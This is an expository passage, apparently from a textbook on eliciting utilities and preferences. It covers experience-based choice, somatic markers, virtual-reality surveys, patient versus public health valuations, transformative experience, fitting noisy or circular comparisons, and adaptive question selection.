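The lotteries in utility questions come with stated probabilities. Outside interviews, people mostly learn about risks by seeing what happens, and this can lead them to choose differently. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave one group of students written descriptions of pairs of options. Another group learned about the same options by pressing two buttons, each of which showed a random outcome from one of the options. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

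| Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble from a description | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 | 36% | 72% |

After sampling, students chose as if the rare outcome of each gamble mattered less, the opposite of the overweighting that prospect theory describes. But the typical student sampled only about 15 times across both buttons. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss.

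Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such unrepresentative samples explain most of the gap. In their view, the students underestimated how likely rare outcomes were, rather than giving them less weight. Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined the available data in 2018 and found that sampling error was a major cause of the gap but didn't account for all of it.

An analyst shouldn't assume that someone who has lived with a risk understands it better. A person who has driven for 20 years without a crash knows a lot about driving but very little about the chance or consequences of a serious accident. The analyst should use the person's own experience for everyday outcomes and statistics on other people's experience for rare ones.

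### Bodily signals as a guide

Bodily feelings may guide judgements as well as distort them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people learn to associate bodily feelings with good and bad outcomes. He called these feelings somatic markers. When a person later considers an option like one that led to such an outcome, the feeling returns and steers them towards or away from it. Damasio developed the idea from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Many of them did well on intelligence tests but ran their lives disastrously.

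Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards one at a time from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but occasional penalties mean that players lose an average of $250 overall for every ten cards. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the penalties are smaller, and players gain an average of $250 for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while patients with this brain damage tend to stay with the $100 decks.

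In a 1997 version, the researchers also measured players' sweating and stopped the game repeatedly to ask what they knew. The ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to choose from one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. The six patients never showed this increase in sweating, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

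Critics have questioned nearly every part of this interpretation:

- Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004. They found that players usually knew which decks were better by the time they began choosing them, so the game doesn't show that the body knows first.
- Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players now sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which suggests that the reaction reflects the size of the stakes.
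- Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out in 2005 that the bad decks look best at first, because their penalties come later. When they rearranged the cards so that penalties came early, patients with the brain damage did as well as healthy players. Their difficulty may have been in changing their minds.
- Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll found in 2001 that people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, who receive much less feedback from their bodies, played normally.

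Damasio's theory allows the brain to simulate a bodily feeling without a signal from the body, which would explain the last result but also makes the theory harder to test. The patients' difficulties in everyday life are real, and emotion very probably contributes to good decisions. But the experiments give an analyst no reason to trust a racing heart over a considered answer, especially about an outcome the person has never encountered.

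### Supplying what is missing

The easiest remedy is to describe the condition better. In Peeters's analysis, patients and others differed by 0.18 standard deviations when the description named the illness and by 0.46 when it didn't, though only three comparisons left out the name. Analysts can also remind people that feelings change. In a 2005 experiment, members of the public judged paraplegia less severe after Laura Damschroder and colleagues asked them to think about how their own reactions to upsetting events had faded. However, this exercise hints at which way people should change their answers, and for chronic pain it would push them the wrong way.

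*Discussion* might help people use the information they already have. Ken Stein and colleagues tried this with a panel of 15 people, who valued health states by standard gamble, discussed them and could then revise their answers. The panel liked the discussions but changed fewer than 4% of the values, and the averages barely moved. Thinking harder can even leave people less satisfied with their choices. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it weeks later than students who chose without writing reasons. Those who wrote reasons may have picked the poster that was easiest to justify.

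Sampling gives people direct experience, but a brief sample may not predict how they will feel about a longer experience. In a 1992 study, Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people eat the same food on eight consecutive days. Participants' predictions of how their liking would change were almost unrelated to how it did change.

*Asking people in the situation itself* means they don't have to imagine it. Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation of situated values*, argue that general rankings of values mean little without a context. An elderly person may value privacy highly and still accept a nursing-home monitoring system that detects falls. They propose a phone app in which people record what matters to them as situations arise. Patients in the dialysis study recorded their mood in a similar way on handheld computers. But the hunger or pain a person feels at the time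 also affects answers given on the spot, as the childbirth study shows.

### Virtual reality

An analyst can use virtual reality to simulate a situation that would be expensive, dangerous or impossible to arrange. In *A stated choice experiment to estimate preference for fully automated taxis*, Yin and Cherchi had 156 people choose between driverless and ordinary taxis in an online survey. About a week later, the same people made similar choices while standing at a virtual taxi rank in Newcastle.

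The researchers estimated how much each feature of a taxi contributed to people's choices. Dividing the effect of a minute's wait by the effect of a pound in cost gives the value of a minute. Online this was 0.130/0.535, or about £14.60 an hour, and in virtual reality it was 0.189/0.629, or £18.00 an hour. Good customer reviews were worth £0.72 online and £1.20 in virtual reality. Trust in automation affected choices only online, while perceived safety and other people's approval affected them only in virtual reality.

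Yin and Cherchi suggest that people valued waiting time more realistically because they could see the queue and the place where they would wait. But they treat the value of travel time as unchanged, although their estimates imply that it rose from about £9.30 to £12.10 an hour, a slightly larger proportional increase than for waiting time. Seeing the queue can't explain the increase for travel time. Everyone did the online survey first, so practice may also have contributed.

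Building the virtual street showed the researchers that some questions were unrealistic. Asking people to imagine the same destination for every trip had seemed normal on a screen but felt awkward at a taxi rank, so the researchers let them choose where to go.

*The utilization of immersive virtual environments for the investigation of environmental preferences* (Birenboim, Dijst and colleagues) compared virtual reality with still pictures as ways of showing people Dutch streets that differed in greenery, traffic and the width of the cycle lane. In the study, 86 people wore a headset and rode a stationary bicycle through the streets, while another 55 rated pictures of them. The riders felt more as if they were there (3.06 against 2.71 on a five-point scale). Traffic, which moved during the ride, accounted for 27% of the three features' combined effect on how safe a street felt to the riders,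 compared with 6% for the people who saw pictures.

But when 66 of the riders returned a week later, their ratings agreed only moderately with their earlier ones, with reliability scores of 0.50 to 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. When the riders took off the headset and ranked pictures of the streets they had just ridden through, the score was 0.68. Novelty may have distracted them at first, since the features of the street explained only 10% of the variation in how attractive they found it in the first session, compared with 34% in the second session and 33% for the pictures. Birenboim and colleagues say they can only assume that greater realism leads to better predictions of real behaviour. Neither they nor Yin and Cherchi compared people's answers with how those people behaved on real streets.

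Vivid presentation can also mislead people. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic dilemmas to 204 participants, mostly students. Half the participants saw drawings and half saw 3D animations. For scenes with little risk of injury, the animation group thought damage to the car mattered less (3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the drawing group) and physical harm to people mattered slightly more. But only 50% of the animation group's judgements correctly classed those scenes as low-risk, compared with 60% of the drawing group's. The animations may have increased people's concern for safety partly by making low-risk scenes look dangerous.

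### Asking people who have lived the outcome

Former patients can disagree with current patients about how good life with an illness is, even though having been both ill and well should make them the ideal judges. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) studied 195 patients who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed it in 100 of them. These former patients gave life with a colostomy much lower time trade-off values than current patients did, and about the same values as 567 members of the public.

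The researchers suggest that the former patients misremembered the experience and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. Another explanation is that their experience really was worse. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months in *Happily Hopeless* and found that those with a permanent colostomy adapted, but those who could expect a reversal did not. The former patients had all had a reversible colostomy, so they may have been right about their own lives but still be poor judges of life with a permanent colostomy. Analysts should therefore look for judges whose condition had the same expected duration, as well as the same symptoms, as the one being evaluated.

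### Whose values should count

If patients and the public disagree, a health agency has to choose whose values to use. If the 1978 dialysis ratings are treated as utilities, keeping a patient alive on dialysis for ten years adds 3.9 QALYs by the public's values and 5.6 by the patients'. Restoring a patient to full health for ten years adds 6.1 by the public's values and 4.4 by the patients'. Using patients' values instead of the public's therefore raises the estimated benefit of extending life with the illness and lowers that of curing it.

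Part of the dispute is about what utility should measure. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good the outcome feels while the person lives through it. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when a sighted person answers a standard gamble or time trade-off about blindness, "we are measuring fear". That fear may deserve some weight, but it is weak evidence of how blind people feel from day to day.

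Riis and colleagues note, however, that people care about meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood, so a healthy person could be wrong about how dialysis feels and still have good reasons to want to avoid it. People also adapt in different ways. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) quotes the example of a cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up wheelchair exercise, and contrasts the cyclist with people who control their disappointment by wanting only what they can still achieve. The cyclist and these people may all be content, but the contentment of those who limit what they want is weaker evidence that they have lost little.

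Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles that argue for using either patients' or the public's values. They tentatively conclude that values based on experience are more accurate, mainly because people in a state of health know more about it. They reject the argument that the public's values must be better because the public pays for healthcare. Taxpayers may have a right to decide how to spend the money, but this doesn't make them well informed about illness. Another common objection is that patients would exaggerate how bad their health is to get more funding. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens the case for treating them. Higher ratings do weaken the case for cures, but they strengthen the case for extending life, as the dialysis example shows.

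NICE uses the public's values for described states, whereas at the time of the review Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency preferred values from people in the state itself. Brazier, Rowen and Karimi (2018), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, separate the question of whose values to use from that of what those people should value. Members of the public can value their own current health, for example, and researchers have built value sets this way in Sweden and Germany. This method needs a very large and varied sample, because few people are in the worst states at any one time, and those who are may be too ill for an interview.

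A doctor advising one patient has less need to choose between the two sets of values. The doctor can explain how people with the condition usually feel after a few years, and then ask what the patient wants. For public spending, experienced values seem the better measure of what an illness is like, but an agency should also check which treatments get lower priority because patients have adapted. Presenting results under both sets of values would show this.

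### Outcomes nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some decisions better information isn't available even in principle. Her best-known example is having a first child. She thinks nobody can know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, so they can't assign it a utility by imagining it. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about, so someone who now values her independence above almost everything may not afterwards. Paul concludes that a person can't make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by comparing what the alternatives would be like for her.

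One reply is to treat an unknown utility like any other uncertainty. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, proposes averaging over the utilities a person might turn out to have. Suppose that Maya gives her life without children a utility of 0.6. From what parents like her report, she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value parenthood at 0.9 and a 30% chance that she would value it at 0.2. Its expected utility is then

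0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

so she should have a child. The dialysis study gives this approach some support. Healthy people who had relied on patients' reports would have predicted their mood much better than they did by imagining it.

Paul objects that this method makes Maya choose her own future from statistics about other people, when such a personal decision should reflect her own understanding of what her life would be like. That description is fair, but it is not obviously a reason to reject the method. People rely on others' reports when they choose a career or a country to live in, and few would call that irrational. Paul suggests that Maya can instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. But an analyst would still have to find out how much that discovery is worth to her compared with everything she might lose.

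The change in what Maya cares about is harder to deal with. Pettigrew's calculation requires the utilities of the present Maya and the future Maya to be on one scale, and as with two different travellers, their preferences alone don't determine that scale. It also requires a weight for each of them. If parenthood would make her stop caring about her independence, her present self may count that as a loss while her future self doesn't. The analyst can calculate the result for several weights. If having a child scores higher than not having one under all of them, Maya doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, she has to decide how far to defer to the person she would become, which she can't learn from parents' reports.

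## Fitting a utility function to noisy and circular comparisons

People don't always give the same answer twice, even about outcomes they know well. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people offered the same choice between gambles again choose the same way only about 75–85% of the time. An analyst with many conflicting comparisons therefore has to look for the utility function that fits them best.

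### Utility plus error

A random utility model assumes that a person has a stable utility for each option but judges it with a random error each time. She chooses the option that seems better at that moment, so she makes more mistakes when two options are close in utility.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in the 1920s. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

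P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because both options carry an error.

Many analysts use the Bradley–Terry model instead, because it is easier to compute:

**P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(A) − u(B)])**

This formula follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, which is close to the normal but has slightly heavier tails. If two options have the same utility, people choose each half the time. If one option's utility is one unit higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The formula is a rearrangement of the one used earlier for discrete choices between health states.

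The analyst then looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. If n(A, B) is the number of times the person chose A over B, these are the utilities that maximise the log-likelihood, a sum over all pairs in both orders:

ln L = Σ n(A, B) · ln P(A over B)

Suppose the traveller from the first section compares each pair of cities ten times over several months. They choose Cardiff over Bangkok eight times, Bangkok over Amsterdam seven times and Cardiff over Amsterdam nine times. With Amsterdam set at 0, the best-fitting utilities are 0.84 for Bangkok and 2.22 for Cardiff. The model predicts 8.0, 7.0 and 9.0 wins, very close to the actual counts.

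### Where the scale comes from

On a scale from 0 to 1, the fit gives Bangkok a utility of 0.84/2.22, or about 0.38. But the traveller's earlier answer about a lottery gave it 0.75. An adviser who used 0.38 would recommend giving up a sure trip to Bangkok for a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, even though the traveller would much prefer the sure trip.

Both sets of answers could be right. The traveller compared no gambles in the second exercise, so the size of each gap between the fitted utilities depends entirely on how often the traveller's choice varied. The fit puts Cardiff far above Bangkok because the traveller rarely chose Bangkok over it. The traveller may like Cardiff much more, or may just find the two easy to compare.

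Money shows the problem most clearly. Maya will always choose £401 over £400, and £1,000 over £400. She never makes a mistake in either comparison, so both gaps should be infinite according to the model, although one pound matters far less to her than £600. (Analysts usually prevent infinite values by adding a penalty for large utilities, but then the penalty determines the size of the gap.)

The model also assumes that errors are equally large for every option. If the traveller knows Cardiff and Amsterdam well but has never been to Bangkok, judgements of Bangkok probably vary more, and the fitted utility gaps between it and the other cities will be too small. Utilities fitted to choices between sure outcomes can still predict similar choices, but an analyst should check them against some choices between lotteries before using them to calculate expected utilities.

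### Fitting choices between lotteries

If the options are lotteries, the stated probabilities can set the scale. The analyst replaces each option's utility with its expected utility and adds a noise scale s, which is larger for people who choose less consistently:

P(W over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[EU(W) − EU(Y)]/s)

Suppose Maya repeatedly chooses between a sure £400 and a chance of £1,000. When the chance is 50%, she takes the £400 half the time, so u(400) = 0.5 whatever the value of s. When the chance is 60%, she takes the £400 only 27% of the time. The expected utilities then differ by 0.1, and odds of 27 to 73 imply a difference of about s, so s is about 0.1.

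An analyst who assumed that s was 0.2 would misread the second result. Odds of 27 to 73 would then imply a difference of 0.2 and a utility of 0.4 for £400, which conflicts with the 0.5 from the first question. The best fit would lie between the two values, even though nothing is wrong with Maya's answers.

Chen and Liu therefore estimate the noise scale and the utility function together. They estimate the utility of every sum of money that appears in the lotteries and join these points with straight lines, without assuming a particular formula for the curve. They require only that utility rises with money, that it never rises faster as the sums grow, and that its slope stays below some limit. The second requirement would be wrong for someone who enjoys risk over part of the range. With these restrictions, a computer can find the best fit without getting stuck at a worse one. Chen and Liu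 prove that the estimates approach the true values as answers accumulate, provided the questions are varied enough and their number grows faster than the number of sums.

They tested the method on a simulated person with a noise scale of 10. When they estimated the scale, the errors shrank towards zero as the number of choices rose to 5,000. When they fixed it at 1 or 100, the errors showed no clear trend. The lack of a trend is partly a result of measuring errors in the ratio of utility to noise scale. The best outcome has a utility of 1, so its correct ratio is 0.1, but fixing the scale at 1 makes the ratio 1 however many choices the person makes.

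The simulated person was also much less consistent than real people. Its utilities ranged from 0 to 1 and the noise scale was 10, so it would choose a sure $100,000 over a sure $0 only 52.5% of the time. In a test with 200 sums and 1,000 well-varied questions, the largest error in the ratio still averaged 0.154, more than the largest true ratio. More consistent respondents should need fewer questions, but Chen and Liu didn't try the method on any.

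### Ratio judgements that don't multiply up

A choice shows only which option is better, so an analyst may want to ask how much better it is. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 works. These ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed two works at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other.

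Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a fixed zero, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility doesn't have. Here, zero would mean that a work made no difference. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, Sempere's description of the app, also defines the ratios in terms of quantity, so rating a paper 50 times as valuable as a book means being indifferent between the paper and 50 books of that value. The results are therefore a value function, and nobody asked the researchers whether they would accept a 1-in-50 chance of the paper in place of the book.

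The researchers mostly agreed about the order of the works but not about the ratios. In one researcher's estimates, the most valuable work was about 10^5 times as valuable as the least valuable, while in another's the ratio was more than 10^12. Some participants were unsure what "value" meant, which may explain part of the difference.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One rated work M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. These ratings imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J (2 × 100 × 2), but the researcher said 33 times when comparing the two directly.

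The usual way to reconcile such answers is to fit the logarithms of the ratios by least squares. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and on a log scale an answer that is double the right value is as wrong as one that is half of it. The logarithms of the three steps add up to ln 400, or 5.99, while the logarithm of the direct answer is ln 33, or 3.50. To make the four judgements consistent, the adjustments to them must total 2.50, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Each adjustment is therefore 0.62, so the three steps shrink by a factor of about 1.87 and the direct ratio grows by the same factor.

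| Comparison | Stated ratio | Fitted ratio | Left over, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| K to J | 2 | 1.07 | +0.62 |
| L to K | 100 | 53.6 | +0.62 |
| M to L | 2 | 1.07 | +0.62 |
| M to J | 33 | 61.6 | −0.62 |

The fit makes M about 62 times as valuable as J. Sempere instead took the geometric mean of all the routes between two works that go steadily up or down. For these four judgements alone, that gives √(400 × 33), or about 115. His rule gives the three-step route the same weight as the direct answer, although the route has three chances for error. Least squares gives the route a third of the direct answer's weight. A reader of Sempere's article suggested fitting the works on a logarithmic scale in this way.

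Weighting all the comparisons equally also assumes that people judge them equally accurately, but they may well judge "twice as good" more accurately than "100 times as good". If errors in the logarithms of the two large ratios are typically twice as big as those for the small ones, the fitted value of M is about 90 times that of J. Sempere later changed the app to accept ranges such as "1 to 10", which would let an analyst give vaguer answers less weight.

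### Separating the circular part

The leftover amounts in the table's last column are +0.62 at every step from J to K to L to M and back to J, since reversing the last comparison changes its sign. They form a circle and favour none of the four works.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows that any set of numerical comparisons splits into two parts, a result known as the Hodge decomposition. The paper treats the options as points on a graph and each comparison as a flow along the line between two of them. One part of the flow consists of differences between scores, so a utility or value function can produce it. The other part is circular, with as much flowing into each point as out of it. There is only one such split, and least squares finds it.

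The circular remainder measures how far the judgements are from fitting any function. If every loop of comparisons is consistent, the remainder is zero. The squares of the two parts add up to the sum of the squared judgements, so the remainder can also be expressed as a share of that sum, which is 4.5% for the four works.

Most of the total comes from the two large ratios. The fit makes K only slightly better than J, and M only slightly better than L, though the researcher judged each to be twice as good. Least squares can even reverse a judgement when the person's ranking contains no contradiction. Suppose the researcher had rated M only three times as valuable as J instead of 33. All four answers would still be consistent with the order J, K, L, M, from least to most valuable. But the fit would change each ratio by a factor of about 3.4, which would put L above M and J above K.

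Jiang and colleagues also divide the remainder into loops of three options and longer loops that can't be broken down into loops of three. If loops of three make up most of the remainder, the ranking is unreliable for options close together but probably reliable for options far apart. In their example, people might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all might prefer the second group to the first.

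A remainder of zero is evidence of consistency only if the questions could have revealed a conflict. Linking 15 works takes at least 14 comparisons, and with only those 14, some value function will fit the answers exactly. Each further comparison closes a loop and provides one check. Sempere's app sorts the works by repeatedly merging ordered lists, which takes up to 45 comparisons for 15 works and so provides up to 31 checks on the ratios. But it never asks a question whose answer could put the works in a circular order, so the design guarantees that his data contain no such circles.

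An analyst can also use the size of the remainder to judge whether random error plausibly explains it. If the researcher's judgements are typically off by a factor of two, four of them together will typically be off by a factor of four. The gap between 400 and 33 is a factor of 12. Random errors would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so they could explain all of it. Errors of that size would almost never explain another researcher's answers, which put one work 10 times above another by one route and 50,000 times above it by a second route.

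### The ranking with the fewest violations

An analyst can look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the person's choices, called the Kemeny ranking, instead of fitting numbers. Suppose the traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff, all equally firmly. Least squares gives the three cities the same score and treats all of the data as circular remainder. Under the Kemeny approach, three rankings tie because each contradicts only one choice, so the analyst has to pick one arbitrarily.

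With many options, the Kemeny ranking is also hard to find. Fifteen options have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings. The same choice can belong to many loops, so the best choice to reverse to break one loop may not be the best for breaking them all. The number of violations also changes in whole steps, so small improvements don't reliably lead to the best ranking. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Least squares only requires solving linear equations. Computers can still find the Kemeny ranking for small sets of options, and it is better than least squares if the analyst wants to keep as many of the person's choices as possible. A later section discusses whether the person has any reason to accept either result.

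### When the conflict isn't noise

All these methods produce an answer regardless of why the comparisons conflict. Suppose someone always chooses chocolate over an apple when hungry and the apple over chocolate when full. If the analyst asks equally often in both states but doesn't record whether the person is hungry, each snack wins half the time. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives both snacks the same utility and treats the variation as error, even though the person makes no errors and their hunger predicts every choice.

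A circle can be just as stable. Jiang and colleagues point out that one person can have circular preferences by judging options on several criteria. Suppose a tenant prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of rent, size and location, and three flats rank as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | X | Y | Z |
| Size | Y | Z | X |
| Location | Z | X | Y |

The tenant prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and will give the same answers every time. Repeating the questions therefore helps distinguish a stable cycle like this from noise. If the answers vary when the setting stays the same, some of the conflict is noise. If they don't, the analyst should look for what differs between the questions before averaging the answers.

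Assuming the wrong theory of choice can also produce the wrong utility function, even without noise. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) separates noise in how people evaluate lotteries from misperceived outcomes and from wrong answers. It gives examples in which a person follows prospect theory, the analyst assumes a simpler theory, and a single answer rules out the person's true utility function. The same thing can happen with the man described earlier, whose utility for money is a straight line but who gives a 75% chance a weight of 0.57. He prefers a sure £600 to a 75% chance of £1,000. An analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that £600 has a utility of at least 0.75, when its true utility is 0.6. More answers of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong curve.

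The opposite mistake is to treat noise as a change of preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the usual pattern in preference reversals, where more people choose the safer bet than price it higher. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the safer bet but makes more errors when naming prices than when choosing. They might choose the safer bet 90% of the time and price it higher only 65% of the time.

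O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which gaps stable preferences could produce and compared these with the results of 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. In a second set of 424 experiments, the figure was 12%.

However, the second set also recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious when choosing than when naming values in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the other half. The rejections could partly reflect the assumption of normal distributions. Still, comparing group percentages seems a much weaker test than comparing each person's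 own answers.

### Comparisons pooled from different people

Analysts often fit one function to comparisons from many people, and this can hide more than noise does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered, how they felt or which criterion they used.

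They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. If we ignore any penalty on large utilities, the best fit predicts the same number of wins for each option as that option had in the data. An option with a higher fitted utility has more predicted wins, so it also had more actual wins.

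Ranking by wins can give a different result from ranking by average utility. In this example, two groups of people value three options, and their numbers are assumed to be on a common scale:

| Option | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 40% of people | Average utility | Average share of wins | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 70% | 1.55 |
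| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 20% | 0 |

A has the highest average utility, and most people prefer it to each of the others. But the fit puts B first, because B beats C every time while A loses to C 40% of the time. If nobody had compared anything with C, A would have come first. The larger group could also put A first by falsely saying they preferred C to B, which would reduce B's share of wins to 40%.

Fitting a different model wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose A's utility for the smaller group is −10 instead of 3. A's average utility falls to 2, the lowest of the three, but every comparison comes out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. The Bradley–Terry fit gets the order right if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option, but there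 is often no reason to expect that.

Their main concern is chatbots, whose developers fit this kind of model to people's comparisons of responses and train the chatbots to give responses that score well. They imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

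Their remedy is to estimate a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

This is Thurstone's formula with a separate σ for each option. A large σ suggests that people disagree about the option or that their answers depend on something missing from the data. The analyst can also calculate the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the options' means. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this for a dataset in which people chose the more helpful chatbot response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmfulness comparisons and only 0.53 for both together. The share was lower for the combined data even though the model had no information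 about which question each person had answered.

They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of the mean, to penalise responses that were helpful but harmful. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary fit to the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. Using the bottom 1% reduced this to 20% in the version above, which assumed a normal distribution, and to 13% in a version that didn't. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

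Caution makes sense when an answer could be harmful, but it could make the grant problem worse. People disagree about whether the chatbot should mention grants, so a rule that penalises disagreement may discourage mentioning them. The developers would do better to record each user's income, fit a separate function for each income group and tell poorer students about the grants. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, they would still have to decide how to weigh a large benefit to a few users against a small annoyance to many.

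## Choosing which question to ask next

Fitting a utility function to noisy answers requires many answers. Chen and Liu's simulated respondent made as many as 5,000 choices, but a real client might put up with 20. Questions take time and effort for both sides, and Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* that asking too many can also make the answers worse. An analyst therefore wants each question to reveal as much as possible.

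Many utility functions are possible before the first question, and each answer rules some of them out. In adaptive elicitation, the analyst chooses the next question based on the functions that remain.

### Narrowing down one utility

Suppose an outcome's utility lies between 0.2 and 0.6, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The analyst can halve this range by offering a choice between that outcome for sure and a lottery with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The outcome's utility is between 0.4 and 0.6 if the respondent chooses it, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if they choose the lottery.

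Say the respondent takes the sure outcome. The analyst next offers a lottery with a 50% chance, and the respondent takes the lottery, so the utility is between 0.4 and 0.5. Three more such questions would narrow the range to a width of 0.0125. Starting with a 25% chance would have been less efficient. If every utility in the original range is equally likely, the respondent has a seven in eight chance of taking the sure outcome, which only reduces the width from 0.4 to 0.35.

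Now suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. (People would then contradict themselves on 18% of repeated choices, which is about what experiments find.) By Bayes' rule, once the respondent has taken the sure outcome over the 40% lottery, the probability that its utility is above 0.4 is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The same two answers as before now give these probabilities:

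| Utility | At the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 25% | 45% | 8% |

If answers never contained errors, the analyst would be certain that the utility was between 0.4 and 0.5, but allowing for errors leaves a one in four chance that it isn't. The second answer makes the lowest range more likely, because taking the lottery is evidence of a low utility.

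An analyst who treats every answer as correct can't recover from a mistaken one. If the true utility is 0.3 but the first answer wrongly puts it above 0.4, the respondent will correctly take every later lottery, and the range will close in on 0.4. Such mistakes are more common when questions halve the range, because those questions tend to compare options that are close in utility.

### Asking what matters to the decision

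A narrower range is only useful if it could change what the analyst recommends. In 2000 the computer scientists Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed choosing questions by their expected benefit to the decision:

1. Give each possible utility function a probability, perhaps based on the utilities of similar people.
2. Find the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over all these functions.
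3. For each possible question, work out which option would be best after each answer, and how much better the decision would be on average.
4. Ask the question with the largest expected benefit and update the probabilities.
5. Stop when the expected loss from deciding now is below some threshold.

Suppose the respondent has to choose between the outcome above, with a utility between 0.2 and 0.6, and a gamble with a 45% chance of the best outcome. The sure outcome has an average utility of 0.4, so without further questions the analyst would recommend the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.45. If we ignore errors, asking the respondent to compare the sure outcome with a 40% lottery raises the expected utility to 0.475. Half the time the respondent prefers the sure outcome, which then has an average utility of 0.5, so the analyst recommends it. Otherwise the analyst still recommends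 the gamble. Asking about a 25% lottery doesn't raise the expected utility, because the analyst would recommend the gamble after either answer.

The best question here is about a 45% lottery, which is the decision itself. The method is more useful when a decision involves many outcomes and is too hard for the respondent to make directly. Its main weakness is the starting probabilities. If they come from other people, someone with unusual preferences may get a recommendation that suits those other people better.

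### Minimax regret and when to stop

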